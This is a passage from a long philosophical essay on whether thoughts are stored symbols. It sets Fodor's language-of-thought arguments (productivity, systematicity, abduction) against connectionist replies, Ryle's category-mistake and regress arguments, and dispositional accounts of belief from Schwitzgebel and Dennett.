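The main opposition came from connectionists, who model the mind as a network of connected units, with no scanner and no cells for symbols. Each unit's activity depends on the weighted activity of the units connected to it. Some connectionists reject the first premise. They argue that nobody can keep track of many neighbours' neighbours, so the supposedly unlimited ability may be an idealisation that needs no explaining. Piccinini adds that an unaided brain can do no more than some machine with a very large but finite number of states. Many kinds of device could match that machine, including some that aren't digital.

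A defender can answer that a child who has learned long multiplication has a method for numbers of any length, even if she loses her place after six digits. That describes the child well, but we know she has the method because someone taught it to her. The dispute about thought is over whether it uses a general method at all.

### Systematicity

In 1988 Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn put more weight on an argument that doesn't mention infinity:

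1. Anyone who can think that the ferry is slower than the bus can also think that the bus is slower than the ferry. This is a psychological law and not a coincidence.
2. A theory of the mind has to explain why the law holds, which is more than being compatible with it.
3. Only representations with reusable parts explain it. "Ferry", "bus" and "is slower than" mean the same in either order.
4. If a network has such representations, it is just one way of building a symbol system. If it lacks them, it leaves the law unexplained.

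Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that networks offer no rival to the classical theory. They didn't deny that an engineer could build a systematic network, but objected that an engineer could just as easily build one that can represent the ferry as slower than the bus but not the bus as slower than the ferry. Being a network therefore doesn't explain why we never meet people who can think one of these thoughts but not the other.

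Connectionists and their allies have disputed almost every part of the argument. Some deny that a mature science of the mind will include representations. Others, including Dennett, think that Fodor and Pylyshyn exaggerated how systematic people are. Terence Horgan and John Tienson suggest that animals are systematic because they have to keep track of objects whose properties keep changing in order to survive. A hen that could represent a fox behind a fence but not a fence behind a fox would not survive long. The psychologist Gary Marcus, by contrast, is willing to use networks to study how brains process symbols.

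Paul Smolensky, David Chalmers and others reject the fourth premise. They argue that a representation can have structure without containing its parts as separate pieces. In a toy example, 5 stands for the ferry and 3 for the bus. A network represents "the ferry is slower than the bus" as the pair (5 + 3, 5 − 3), or (8, 2), and "the bus is slower than the ferry" as (3 + 5, 3 − 5), or (8, −2). Neither pair contains a 5 or a 3, but both numbers can be recovered from the first pair, since (8 + 2)/2 is 5 and (8 − 2)/2 is 3. The network can also reverse the comparison without taking the pair apart, by changing the sign of the second number.

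Every part of a sentence has its own cell on the tape of Turing's machine. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin's test of classical structure was whether the parts are present whenever the whole is. They argued that parts that can only be recovered from the whole cannot explain inference the way a C written in the fifth cell does. Chalmers and others replied that neural networks can perform operations that depend on a sentence's structure without first recovering its parts. The philosopher Murat Aydede thinks such a network might still count as using Mentalese, which would make the dispute partly about how to use the term.

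Fodor and Pylyshyn's own account may also have more trouble meeting the demand in the second premise than they allowed. Someone could write a symbol system whose grammar permits "ferry" only before "is slower than", so the classical framework guarantees systematicity, as the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry says it does, only if we assume a grammar without such gaps. A connectionist could make a similar assumption about how a network encodes things. Piccinini cites work from 2022 to 2024 as evidence that nonclassical systems can be systematic enough. If he is right, that undermines the claim that only symbols could produce systematicity, but it still doesn't explain why human minds in general are systematic.

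A companion argument is that people who can draw one inference can also draw others of the same form. Someone who can conclude that the bridge is closed from "the bridge is closed and it is raining" can also conclude that the shop is open from "the shop is open and it is Monday". A symbol machine can do both with a single operation, which detaches whatever comes before "and". Horgan and Tienson answer that people break the rules of logic more often than they would if they were following rigid mechanical rules.

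Piccinini objects that arguments of this kind show at best that the classical theory explains some ability and that a particular alternative does not. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that one simple kind of network cannot compute "one or the other but not both". That limit does not apply to all networks, since those with an extra layer of units can compute it.

### Complex information processing

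One further argument has only two premises, and Piccinini endorses it himself:

1. Sufficiently complex information processing requires computation.
2. The brain's cognitive systems process information in sufficiently complex ways.

It follows that the relevant processes in the brain are computations. He supports the first premise by saying that computation is the only known physical process that can transform information-bearing states in ways that match their meaning.

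A connectionist can accept all of this, because networks compute too. The argument favours computation of some kind, but not computation over sentences or digits in particular. Its first premise is also stronger than the evidence for it, since knowing of no other way does not show that there is none. Processing can match meaning only if there are states with meaning, so the argument assumes that the brain has such states and cannot show that it does.

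### What the brain would have to contain

Piccinini separates three claims that are often conflated in arguments about the language of thought. Representational versions hold that some mental states represent things in a language-like way, with parts that act as subject and predicate and combine into simple and then complex sentences. Computational versions add that the mind computes over these representations in ways that fit their meaning. The classical version adds that both the representations and the computations are digital, so that inner sentences are strings of sharply distinct digits. Porot and Mandelbaum (2025), in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, define the hypothesis as a thesis about the structure of mental representations, which need not involve digits.

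The representational claim requires brain states that share some of the structure of language. Piccinini thinks there is strong evidence for such states. People understand and produce complex sentences, and recorded brain activity mirrors some of the structure of those sentences. Many people experience inner speech, which also has a neural signature. Some thoughts have features such as tense and grammatical person, and nobody has shown that these exist apart from natural language. But this evidence concerns thinking closely tied to languages such as English or Polish, and Fodor's Mentalese was supposed to be distinct from all of those and to exist before a child learns any of them.

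The computational claim requires only generic computation, whose rules don't depend on what the states are made of. Neuroscientists describe much of what neurons do by the rate and timing of their electrical spikes, without mentioning the chemistry, and engineers have reproduced some of these principles in artificial networks. Piccinini thinks this evidence and the argument from complex information processing together make the computational claim likely.

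The classical claim requires much more, including a digital code in the brain and machinery that operates on it. A processor that draws on stored sentences also requires a separate memory and a way to find the right item in it. Fodor's 1975 version requires stored programs as well. Piccinini argues that neuroscientists have found none of this. The rate and timing of a neuron's spikes are what make a difference, and both vary by degrees. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled neurons as digital in 1943 because a neuron either fires a spike or doesn't. But no clock divides the brain's time into slots, so there is no fact about whether a moment without a spike is a 0. The same populations of neurons also process information, learn and remember, whereas a conventional computer has separate parts for processing and memory. If Piccinini is right, the processing claim can still be true, but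 Fodor loses his main reason for believing in discrete stored sentences.

Behaviour alone seems unable to settle the question. In some experiments, researchers hide a reward in one of two cups behind a screen and then show that one cup is empty. People and some other animals choose the other cup without checking it, as if they had reasoned "A or B; not A; so B". Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum use this as evidence for an inner language with logical words. Piccinini replies that a fairly simple network could do something equivalent without symbols for "or" or "not".

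Two anonymous readers of his paper objected that graded, noisy neurons might together carry out a digital computation at a higher level, as one computer can simulate another. Piccinini replies that such a simulated computer is software in the memory of a digital computer, so the objection assumes digital hardware, which is what is in dispute. This reply seems too narrow, because the objection only requires large groups of neurons to pass through states that correspond to symbols. Language models show how much the level of description matters, since Piccinini classes them as nonclassical because they encode information in continuous values, yet they run on digital chips. His better reply is that making graded states behave digitally takes very precise timing and control, and that there is no evidence of either in the brain.

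That answer depends on how good the methods for finding such evidence are. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience techniques to a simple microprocessor whose design was fully known, and the techniques failed to reveal how it was organised. Piccinini points out that an earlier team had succeeded with finer methods. He also says that anyone who believes in a hidden digital level should provide some evidence for it. That is fair, but the microprocessor study should make people less confident that such a level would already have been found if it existed.

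### Where Fodor thought the theory stops

Fodor never thought that computation over inner sentences explained the whole mind. In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), he wrote that it hadn't occurred to him that anyone could think this account was "a very large part of the truth". He expected it to work for specialised systems, or modules, and to fail for the general-purpose thinking people use to combine what they know, deliberate and plan.

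His main example was abduction, or reasoning to the best explanation. A closed bridge would explain the barrier Ana sees, but so would forgetful workmen or a film crew. Which explanation is best depends on her other beliefs, and almost anything could matter, including a remark her cousin made last week about actors at the hotel. But the rule in the six-step machine operates only on the symbols it is given. Wilson, in *What Computations (Still, Still) Can't Do*, describes Fodor's objections as resting on a supposed tension between local computation and global thinking.

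Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, reconstruct his argument in ten steps. Fodor's own example was the thought that there will be no wind tomorrow, which complicates a plan to sail to Chicago but not a plan to drive there. In outline, the argument is:

1. How much a belief complicates a plan or a theory matters to thinking.
2. If the classical theory is true, this must depend on the syntax of the inner sentence, which is the same in every context.
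3. A feature that is the same in every context can only add the same amount of complication each time.
4. But the same belief complicates some plans a great deal and others hardly at all.

So the classical theory, taken as a general account of thinking, is false.

Ludwig and Schneider reply that the argument defeats itself, because Fodor's own definitions and assumptions show that one of its premises is false. The third premise looks vulnerable. A key has the same shape at every door but opens only some of them. Likewise, an inner sentence about the wind could keep the same syntax whether the plan is to sail or to drive. A computation that uses both the sentence and the plan could still give a different result in each case. Ludwig and Schneider allow that thinking might still depend on features of inner sentences that vary with context, but they regard this as an empirical question and think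 the answer is probably no.

In *So How Does the Mind Work?*, Pinker says Fodor attacked a view that Pinker doesn't hold. Pinker claims that the mind is a computational system, not that it is built like a Turing machine, so he considers the practical limits of Turing machines irrelevant. This is a legitimate defence of computation in general, but not of the classical theory Fodor was criticising. In *The Mind Almost Works That Way*, Clarke tries to show how a mind made up of many specialised modules could manage abduction after all.

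Even if Fodor's argument about complication fails, Ana still has to find her cousin's remark among everything else she remembers. *Yes, it does*, another reply to Fodor, treats this relevance problem as a separate difficulty. A machine that compared the barrier with every stored sentence in every combination would take far too long, and a machine that checked only the relevant sentences would first need a way to tell which those were. Language models partly avoid this problem for the text they are given. At each step they compute how much weight to give to many earlier tokens at once, so a remark from several pages back can affect the next word. This is nonclassical computation on Piccinini's classification, so it supports Pinker's broad claim about computation more than it supports the idea of inner sentences.

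## Ryle's charge of a category mistake, and the replies

Fodor and the connectionists disagree about what sort of inner process thinking is. Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, thought that theorists who ask such questions often start with the mistake of treating "mind" and "thinking" as if they named a machine and its parts. He argued this in *The Concept of Mind* in 1949, twenty-six years before Fodor published *The Language of Thought*.

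### The university, the team spirit and the sedan-chair

In *Descartes' myth*, the book's first chapter, Ryle (1949) explains what he means by a category mistake with two examples. A visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries, museums and offices, and then asks where the university is. He expects one more institution, but the university is just the way those institutions fit together, so anyone who has seen them and understands how they cooperate has seen the university. Another visitor, watching cricket for the first time, learns what the bowlers, batsmen and fielders do and asks whose job it is to supply the team spirit. Team spirit is, roughly, the keenness with which the players do their jobs rather than a further job, so a fielder who chases the ball keenly isn't doing two things.

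These visitors don't know how to use the words "university" and "team spirit". Ryle was more interested in people who use a word correctly every day and go wrong only when they theorise. John Doe can talk sensibly about the Average Taxpayer, but if he takes the Average Taxpayer for a fellow citizen, one he never meets, he may come to think of him as a kind of ghost. Ryle thought people came to believe in an immaterial mind through a similar mistake.

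Ryle tested for a category mistake by joining two terms with "and" and seeing whether the result was absurd. A shopper who buys a left glove and a right glove can list both, but it would be absurd to list the pair as a third purchase. Ryle also cites an old joke, "She came home in a flood of tears and a sedan-chair" (a sedan-chair is an enclosed seat that bearers carry on poles). Either half would be fine alone, but "in" has a different sense in each. Ryle held that "there are bodies and there are minds" is absurd for the same reason.

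The test gives mixed results when applied to thoughts as stored information. "Ana left the house with an umbrella and the belief that the bridge was closed" sounds comic in the same way, which suggests that having a belief isn't much like having an umbrella. But "Ana's note and Ana's memory both contain the news about the bridge" sounds ordinary. Ryle could reply that ordinary-sounding phrases are where theorists go wrong, but then his charge would no longer rest on the test. Dennett, in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, warns readers not to expect a precise definition of category mistakes or a proof that they are fallacies, because Ryle gave neither.

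Dennett, who wrote his dissertation under Ryle, offers an example of his own. A man with an overdraft of £200.43 concludes that his bank is holding that quantity of "anti-cash" in a container with his name on it, and wonders how the bank insulates it. When he pays in £300.46, he supposes that the cash and the anti-cash meet in an explosion that leaves £100.03. A bank balance sums up what the bank is disposed to do, such as paying his bills up to a certain amount and charging him interest, but the man, though his arithmetic is correct, thinks it reports what is in a container. The bank has machinery for keeping track of this, but a financial genius needn't know anything about it. Dennett admits that minds are harder than banks. Ryle took it on faith that discoveries about the brain would shed little light on his questions, and Dennett thinks Ryle might have been right if brains were no more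 complicated than banks.

### Descartes' ghost and Fodor's sentences

Ryle was attacking a theory that he traced chiefly to René Descartes. On this theory, a person's body is in space and obeys mechanical laws, while the mind is not in space and does not obey those laws, and only its owner can inspect it directly. Ryle called this "the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine". In Ryle's account, Galileo had shown that mechanics could cover everything in space. Descartes accepted this as a scientist, but he could not accept that people differ from clockwork only in complexity. So he kept the framework of mechanics, with its things, states and causes, and added minds as a second, non-mechanical set of things, states and causes, which Ryle called "bits of not-clockwork".

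Ryle accepted that mental processes occur, and gave doing long division and making a joke as examples. But he denied that "there occur mental processes" means the same sort of thing as "there occur physical processes", and so denied that one could list both kinds side by side. He thought that materialists, who reduce the mind to matter, were also answering an improper question, like whether a shopper bought two gloves or a pair.

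The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* argues that many readers have misread Ryle as a behaviourist who wanted to translate all talk of minds into talk of behaviour. According to the entry, Ryle thought that the list of things someone might do because of a belief is open-ended and includes silent imagining. The entry's author, Julia Tanney, acknowledges that hers is not the standard reading and that even many of Ryle's students disagreed with it.

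The case for extending Ryle's charge to inner symbols, which his book was not about, comes mainly from Tanney. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle*, she says that the mistake is at its worst in the idea that mental words pick out inner, probably physical events that have content and cause behaviour. This fairly describes Fodor's account of Ana's inner sentences. In her *Volume Introduction* to a journal issue on Ryle, Tanney complains that current debates take such states for granted, which makes his arguments hard to see.

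Tanney (2009), in *Ryle's Regress and the Philosophy of Cognitive Science*, quotes Fodor as admitting that if it is a mistake to explain behaviour by underlying psychological mechanisms, "I'm in trouble". He thought it wasn't a mistake, and that the followers of Ryle and Wittgenstein had confused mentalism, which explains behaviour by inner mental states, with dualism, which says that those states belong to a non-physical substance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* reports that he called this confusion the tradition's "original sin". This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that inner causes must be non-physical, but Tanney objects to treating mental states as hidden causes at all, whether physical or not.

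Ryle commented on Fodor once, in a letter to Dennett in February 1976, eight months before he died. *Gilbert Ryle's Last Letter to Dennett* (Dennett 1999) reproduces it. Ryle had read Dennett's review of Fodor's book and wanted to know what its "representations" were supposed to be. He asked whether, if he went through the Greek alphabet in a sing-song, then muttering, then under his breath and finally in his head, only the last performance would count as internal. This example does not apply to Fodor's inner sentences, which are not things that people hear in their heads.

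Ryle spoke more directly to whether thoughts are information when he wrote in the same letter that thinking is "precisely not giving oneself 'information'". He described it as what people do, often in vain, when they don't have the information they want: "It's hunting, not swallowing". Ana, wondering how to get across the river, is not telling herself something she already knows. This is a good objection to the idea that thinking consists in having or receiving information, but not to the idea that it is information *processing*, because a navigation program also lacks a route until its search has found one.

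### When a true statement sounds like a mistake

In the 1950s the philosophers Ullin Place and J. J. C. Smart argued that having a sensation is a process in the brain. To many people this sounded like a category mistake, because a movement in the brain can be circular, but it seems to make no sense to call the experience of seeing yellow circular.

Place replied in 1956 that a cloud is a mass of tiny droplets, although "cloud" doesn't mean "mass of droplets" and nobody looking up at one sees droplets. In 1959 Smart added the example of lightning, which is an electrical discharge. He agreed that words for experiences and words for brain processes follow different rules. He claimed only that they may refer to the same thing, and that if they do, people could adopt a convention for describing experiences in physical terms.

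These examples show that a statement can sound like a category mistake and still be true, so Ryle's test cannot refute a scientific theory by itself. "The thought that struck Ana at six o'clock was a pattern of activity behind her forehead" sounds strange, but it could be a discovery. However, Place applied this reply only to sensations and other conscious experiences. He thought that an account in terms of dispositions, like Ryle's, was basically right for believing and wanting. The reply also assumes that the mental word names something, as "lightning" does. Ryle thought that mental words can mislead in the way "the Average Taxpayer" does. That phrase doesn't name a particular person, so nobody will ever discover that the Average Taxpayer is Richard Roe of 14 Mill Lane. The example of lightning is not enough to show that Ryle was wrong about mental words.

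Ryle also held that a sentence that commits a category mistake is nonsense, neither true nor false. In a 2013 book on the subject, the philosopher Ofra Magidor argues that such sentences are grammatical and meaningful, but odd because a presupposition fails. "Ben has stopped smoking" is an odd thing to say if Ben never smoked, because it presupposes that he did. "The number two is green" is odd in the same way, because it presupposes that the number two has a colour.

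If Magidor is right, "Ana's belief is in her brain" presupposes that beliefs have locations. People who don't accept this will find the sentence odd, but that doesn't settle whether beliefs have locations. Ryle could still be right that a whole theory of mind rests on a false presupposition, but he would have to show that the presupposition is false.

Ryle's charge is fairly easy to support for contents. If Ana and Ben can think the same thing in different houses, it is hard to see how *what* they think could be three centimetres behind Ana's left ear. Someone who lists her brain state, the ink on her note and the content as three items, each with its own place, makes a mistake very like the glove-buyer's. But Ryle needs further arguments for acts and states of thinking. He had at least three, and some work much better than others against a computational theory.

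### Do mental words name hidden causes?

One argument starts from how well people use mental words about each other:

1. People regularly say correctly what others believe, want or are trying to do, and they correct one another when they get it wrong.
2. They do this without access to anything hidden inside the other person.
3. If mental words named hidden causes, people without access to those causes could never tell whether they were using the words correctly.

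It follows that mental words don't name hidden causes.

This is a strong argument against Descartes. On his theory, only Ana could observe her episodes of believing, so nobody could have found out which behaviour goes with them. Ben would then have no good grounds for saying that she believes anything. Ryle added that philosophers first built theories of the mind to explain how people successfully use words like "believes", and Descartes's theory would make that success impossible.

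Tanney thinks the argument works equally well against theories in which mental words name computations or events in neurons. Most people know nothing about these either, so their everyday judgements about minds would again depend on something hidden from them in practice, even if they could in principle discover it.

But something can be hidden in practice without being hidden in principle. Doctors recognised measles by its spots long before anyone had identified the virus. They could use the word correctly because the spots were a fairly reliable sign of the illness, and later research could check the connection. "Belief" might similarly name an inner state that people recognise by its effects. So the premise that people could never tell whether they were using the words correctly is doubtful if beliefs are brain states, though it is plausible if they are states of an immaterial mind.

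Tanney agrees that some concepts, such as "disease" and "poison", invite a search for a hidden mechanism, but she denies that "belief" and "reason" do. She adapts an image of Ryle's to explain why. A train ticket entitles a passenger to travel, but it would be a mistake to list the ticket with the pistons and levers when explaining how the train moved. Tanney suggests that Ana's reasons similarly help to explain what Ana did without being among the causes of her body's movements.

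An argument that Donald Davidson made famous in 1963 challenges this view. Suppose Ana has two good reasons to take the ferry, that the bridge is closed and that her cousin works on board, but she goes only because of the bridge. Both reasons would justify the trip, but Davidson held that the first is the reason she acted on because it was a cause of her action. A follower of Ryle could say instead that Ana would have driven if the bridge had been open, whether or not her cousin worked on the ferry. That answer appeals to nothing hidden, but it doesn't explain why she would have driven. A computational theory is one attempt to explain that.

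Dennett separates questions about what people do from questions about how their brains make it possible. Ryle asked the first sort, and much of what cognitive scientists say about computation answers the second, so the two needn't conflict. A problem arises when someone claims, as Fodor did, that for Ana to believe something *is* for her to have a particular relation to an inner sentence. That claim combines the two sorts of question, and Ryle's argument at least shows that people's skill with the word "believe" doesn't directly support it.

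### The regress

Ryle's best-known argument concerns intelligent action. He was attacking what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that acting intelligently means first thinking about what to do and then doing it. The argument can be set out like this:

1. Suppose that an action is intelligent only if an inner act of thinking about how to do it comes first, and that the person must perform this inner act intelligently as well.
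2. Thinking about how to do something is itself an activity that people perform well or badly.
3. The inner act therefore needs an earlier act of thinking, which needs one before it, and so on without end.
4. Nobody can get through an endless series of acts before doing anything.

Since people do act intelligently, the supposition must be false. Ana may decide to take the ferry by applying the rule "if a bridge is closed, look for another way across". But she can choose a sensible rule or a silly one, and if choosing sensibly always required another rule, she would have to choose that rule sensibly too, and so on, and would never act. Ryle concluded that some intelligent action doesn't result from prior thinking. He pointed out that people reasoned correctly before Aristotle wrote down any rules of reasoning, and that Aristotle could write them down only because people were already applying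 them.

The philosopher Carl Ginet objected to the supposition as Ryle stated it. Someone who leaves a room uses her knowledge that the door opens if she turns the knob and pushes, but she uses it automatically, without putting it into words even silently. If people can use what they know without first considering it, they can act on knowledge without starting a regress. Tanney replies in her encyclopedia notes that it isn't clear what this adds to the explanation or what would count as evidence for it. Perhaps we are just happy to say either that the woman knows *that* the knob opens the door or that she knows *how* to open it. Ginet's point still seems to avoid the regress, which is enough for his objection.

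Fodor thought that a child learns the English word "chair" by forming hypotheses in Mentalese about what the word applies to. But then how does the child understand Mentalese? If the answer is another inner language, the regress has begun. Fodor replied by comparing English to a programming language and Mentalese to the machine language underneath it. A computer has to translate a program into machine language before running it, but it doesn't have to translate machine language into anything, because engineers have built the computer so that each machine-language formula corresponds directly to a physical state or operation.

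Dennett praised this solution in his review of Fodor's book. In a computer, he wrote, a command to dig more or less "goes straight to the shovel", with nobody in between to understand and obey it. More generally, a psychologist may explain an ability by supposing that there are little agents in the head, or homunculi, as long as each has a simpler job than the whole person. The psychologist then explains the work of those homunculi using stupider ones, until the jobs are so simple that a mechanism can do them and no homunculi remain.

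This attacks the premise that the inner operations are things people do well or badly. In the six-step machine whose output was that Ana should take the ferry, "move right" was neither clever nor stupid. If all the simplest operations are like that, they need no earlier thinking to guide them, and the regress stops. A dualist could try the same reply, but would have to say what the simplest operations of an immaterial mind are and how they work, and Descartes' theory describes the mind mostly by what it is not.

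A related argument is that Mentalese explains nothing, because it has the same features it was supposed to explain in English. Margolis and Laurence (1999) reject this argument in *Where the Regress Argument Still Goes Wrong*. Their rejection seems reasonable, since an explanation isn't empty merely because it leaves something else to explain.

### Tanney's rejoinder to Fodor

Fodor also replied that Ryle had confused two kinds of explanation. His example was the slogan that Wheaties, a breakfast cereal, is the breakfast of champions. We could explain what makes it the breakfast of champions by saying that a fair number of champions eat it, which just spells out what the slogan means. We could also give a causal explanation, perhaps one that mentions the vitamins in the flakes. Both explanations can be true, so even if Ana's decision counts as rational because it fits her beliefs and desires,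 a psychologist can still ask what process in her produced the fit.

Fodor also proposed such a process. Ana, at the barrier, believes she can take the ferry, drive to the other bridge or go home. She works out the probable consequences of each option, ranks them, and chooses based on the ranking and the probabilities. Fodor found this "overwhelmingly plausible" for at least some decisions. He granted that angels might be rational by reflex, but suggested that something like this process is "empirically necessary" for humans.

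Tanney answers that the Wheaties example helps only if the champions eat the cereal because of something in it. They might eat it because the manufacturer pays them to, and then a chemist would not find the reason by studying the flakes. She imagines an anthropologist from Mars who examines a chess bishop in his laboratory to find out what gives it the power to move diagonally. The bishop's material matters somewhat, since ice would make a poor chess piece, but its power to move diagonally comes from the rules of the game. Tanney thinks that psychologists who look inside the skull for what makes people rational may be making the Martian's mistake.

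Tanney also objects to Fodor's step from saying that people make "some decisions" by this process to saying that it is "necessary for human beings". Fodor admits that someone could follow the process using superstitious beliefs or bad arithmetic and not act rationally, and that a being could act rationally without it. Tanney asks why, then, we should suppose that a hidden version of it must occur whenever Ana acts sensibly without deliberating. She allows that built-in mechanical steps might stop the regress, but argues that they have so little in common with deliberating that the plausibility of the original story no longer supports them. She makes a similar complaint about language learning. Fodor says that nobody has to learn Mentalese because it is innate, but she argues that he hasn't shown that children need it to learn English, rather than just needing training, practice and an inborn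 knack for noticing similarities.

This is a good criticism of the deliberation story, but Tanney goes too far when she says that because rational action doesn't *conceptually* require such operations, it makes no sense to look for mechanisms that carry them out. Flying doesn't conceptually require feathers, since bats and aeroplanes fly without them, but it is reasonable to ask whether sparrows need them. Fodor's "empirically necessary" can be read the same way. His claim then needs evidence, and the arguments from productivity and systematicity were meant to provide some. Tanney's criticism of the deliberation story doesn't answer those arguments, whatever their faults.

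The chess example also supports both sides. Only the rules of chess explain why a bishop may move diagonally, but to explain why a chess program moved its bishop to a particular square, one has to look at the program.

Another of Tanney's points holds up better. As a child she put a cup of milk into a cookie mixture when the recipe called for a tablespoon. We can explain what went wrong by pointing to the recipe, which set a standard she failed to meet. A law of nature sets no such standard. Fodor had said that planets merely conform to Kepler's laws of planetary motion, whereas organisms follow rules unconsciously, because a representation of the rule helps to cause what they do. Tanney replies that the comparison was never apt, because nothing could count as a planet following Kepler's laws badly. If the rules in Ana's brain are simply processes that engineering or evolution has built in,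 her brain runs through them just as lawfully when she reasons badly as when she reasons well, which leaves open what makes the bad reasoning a mistake.

The machine with the wrong table, which would have written that the bridge was closed just because Ana should take the ferry, raised the same difficulty. A computational theorist needs to explain what the brain's symbols mean and what its processes are *supposed* to do, and the fact that they are computations doesn't explain either. Theories of biological function try to, but none is generally accepted. Fodor was not persuaded by the Rylean tradition. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *LOT 2* quotes his later verdict, "Descartes was right and Ryle was wrong", which referred to his view that knowing facts comes before knowing how to do things.

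### What the Thinker is doing

*The Concept of Mind* deals mostly with thinking that shows in what people do, and Ryle came to feel that it had neglected people who sit still and think. He spent much of his later career on the question of what the figure in Rodin's sculpture *The Thinker* is doing, with his chin on his hand. These papers contain a third argument, which could be put as follows:

1. If thinking were a process like digesting, it would consist of certain standard operations, and every case of thinking would contain them.
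2. Cases of thinking don't share any such operations.
3. The same operation can also be part of thinking on one occasion and not on another.

So what makes something thinking isn't that it contains particular ingredients.

Ryle gave many examples to show how varied thinking is. An architect can think out a plan by moving toy bricks around. Mozart could compose by humming, and the result was something to play, not something to state. In his letter to Dennett, Ryle added searching for the right hole for a jigsaw piece and hunting for misprints. Only some of this thinking involves talking to oneself, and talking to oneself isn't always thinking, as when a line from a song keeps going round in one's head.

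Ryle explained what makes the difference by distinguishing thin from thick descriptions. On the thinnest description, the Thinker is murmuring syllables to himself. On a thicker one, he is trying them out to see whether they will lead him to a proof. The murmuring and the trying out are one activity, just as a statesman who ends a war by signing a treaty performs one act. The thick description includes what he is trying to achieve, and so what would count as success or failure. If Ana mutters "bridge, ferry, seven o'clock", she may be working out how to get to work or just repeating words that have stuck in her mind, and a recording might sound the same in both cases.

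Ryle never found a theory to hold all this together. Tanney's *A Peg for Some Thoughts* (2014) reports that he told an interviewer he had collected a hat, a cap, a mackintosh and a scarf but had no peg to hang them on. The philosopher Bernard Williams, who knew him well, was harsher in his review of the late papers for the London Review of Books. He said that Ryle had largely given up his earlier talk of categories and had put nothing in its place to explain why we can learn about thinking from facts about words. Ryle noted that we can say someone knows *who* stole the jewels, but not that someone believes who stole them, and he took this to support the view that knowledge isn't a kind of belief. Williams replied that someone who knows who stole the jewels knows, of some person, *that* this person stole them, and this knowledge could well be a kind of belief.

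The distinction between thin and thick descriptions doesn't depend on arguments like that one. It challenges the view that thinking is simply the processing of stored items. A spreadsheet that doubles a column of figures and a person working out a budget may carry out the same multiplications. If only one of them is thinking, carrying out those multiplications isn't enough for thinking. Defenders of the computational theory usually accept this and say that thinking depends on the right kind of computation.

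Defenders of the computational view can also reject the premise that a process must have the same visible ingredients in every case. A chess program and a spelling checker look very different to their users, though the hardware runs both using the same few basic operations. Human thinking could likewise vary as much as Ryle said and still consist of computations that nobody notices. Defenders could even try to capture the thick description itself, by specifying a system that produces candidates, tests them against a goal and keeps those that pass.

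Ryle was less hostile to this last idea than one might expect. In the same letter where he made fun of Fodor, he called Dennett's paper on generating and testing possibilities "really powerful and new". He wanted to add a third stage, practice, in which people go over what they have found until they can use it without effort. He wrote that teachers can then drill into "comparative dullards" what it took a Newton to discover, and that people can afterwards put at least fragments of it into machines.

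## Whether beliefs and memories are stored items

Ryle's later papers are about people who are actively thinking, but Ana presumably still believes that the bridge is closed when she is asleep. Philosophers disagree about what her belief consists of while she sleeps, and whether it makes sense to speak of stored thoughts depends largely on who is right.

### What Ana has while she sleeps

On Fodor's account, Ana has an inner sentence in her memory that she can use as a premise when she plans her journey. This explains why she heads for the ferry in the morning without a reminder. The account also allows for lapses, because standing beliefs differ in how easily people can recall them, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out. Ana might not remember the closure until she picks up her car keys.

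For Ryle, Ana's belief is a disposition. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has revived this view and broadened it to cover what people would feel and think as well as do. Ana would warn Ben, feel surprised if a bus came over the bridge, and conclude that the market will be quiet. Schwitzgebel compares believing something to having a personality trait, which a person can match well or badly. In one example, a man reads an email announcing that the bridge on his way to work will be closed, and later drives towards it as usual. Schwitzgebel says the man partly believed that it was closed, and that once we have listed what he was and wasn't disposed to do, we have nothing more to find out.

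A defender of stored sentences will think there is more to find out about the driver, such as whether the sentence was in his memory all along and habit took over before he retrieved it. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, describe Schwitzgebel's account as a slightly altered version of the old dispositional one and argue against it. The storage theorist also has a good explanation of why dispositions change together. If Ana hears that the bridge has reopened, she stops planning around the closure, warning people and being surprised by buses. A change in one stored item would account for all of this. But the driver's dispositions did not change together, so a storage theorist has to add something about habit to explain his behavior.

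To predict what Ana will do, we can treat her as a rational agent, work out what she ought to believe and want given her situation, and expect her to act accordingly. Dennett called this the intentional stance. On his account, Ana's believing that the bridge is closed consists in this method reliably predicting her behavior when we attribute that belief to her.

Dennett denied that beliefs exist only in the mind of whoever uses them to predict behavior. He imagined a Martian who can calculate the path of every particle, competing with a human who overhears one side of a phone call. The woman on the phone repeats her husband's news that he is bringing his boss home, and asks him to buy wine. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction only after an enormous calculation, and finds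 the human's success miraculous. Dennett concluded that the human had used a pattern that was really there. He accepted that something in the brain produces such patterns, but not that it must contain a separate item for each belief.

The usual objection to defining beliefs as patterns in behavior is that very different machinery could produce the same pattern. If a gigantic table of ready-made responses controlled a body that behaved just like a particular person, an interpreter would attribute all of that person's beliefs to it, though it would only be looking up responses. No such table would fit in the universe, so the case is irrelevant in practice. But the objection is about what belief is, and an impossible machine can still be a fair test of a definition.

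### Zebras without overcoats

Most people already believed that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats before they read this example from Dennett. Nobody supposes that they had stored a sentence about it, or that Ana had stored one about the bridge being closed to ice cream vans, so not every belief can be a stored item.

A storage theorist can reply that people believe whatever they can quickly derive from what they have stored. This seems to count too much as belief. Ana can work out in a couple of seconds that 48 + 27 is 75, but it would be odd to say that she has believed it since primary school. The view would also mean that nobody could fail to notice an easy consequence of their beliefs, because they would already believe it. Alternatively, the theorist can say that Ana was only disposed to *form* a belief about zebras before the question came up. The philosopher Robert Audi defended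 a similar distinction between having a belief and being ready to acquire one. However, a zebra in an overcoat would have startled Ana even before anyone asked her about it, so something in her already ruled it out. That could be a general picture of what zebras look like, with nothing in it about clothes.

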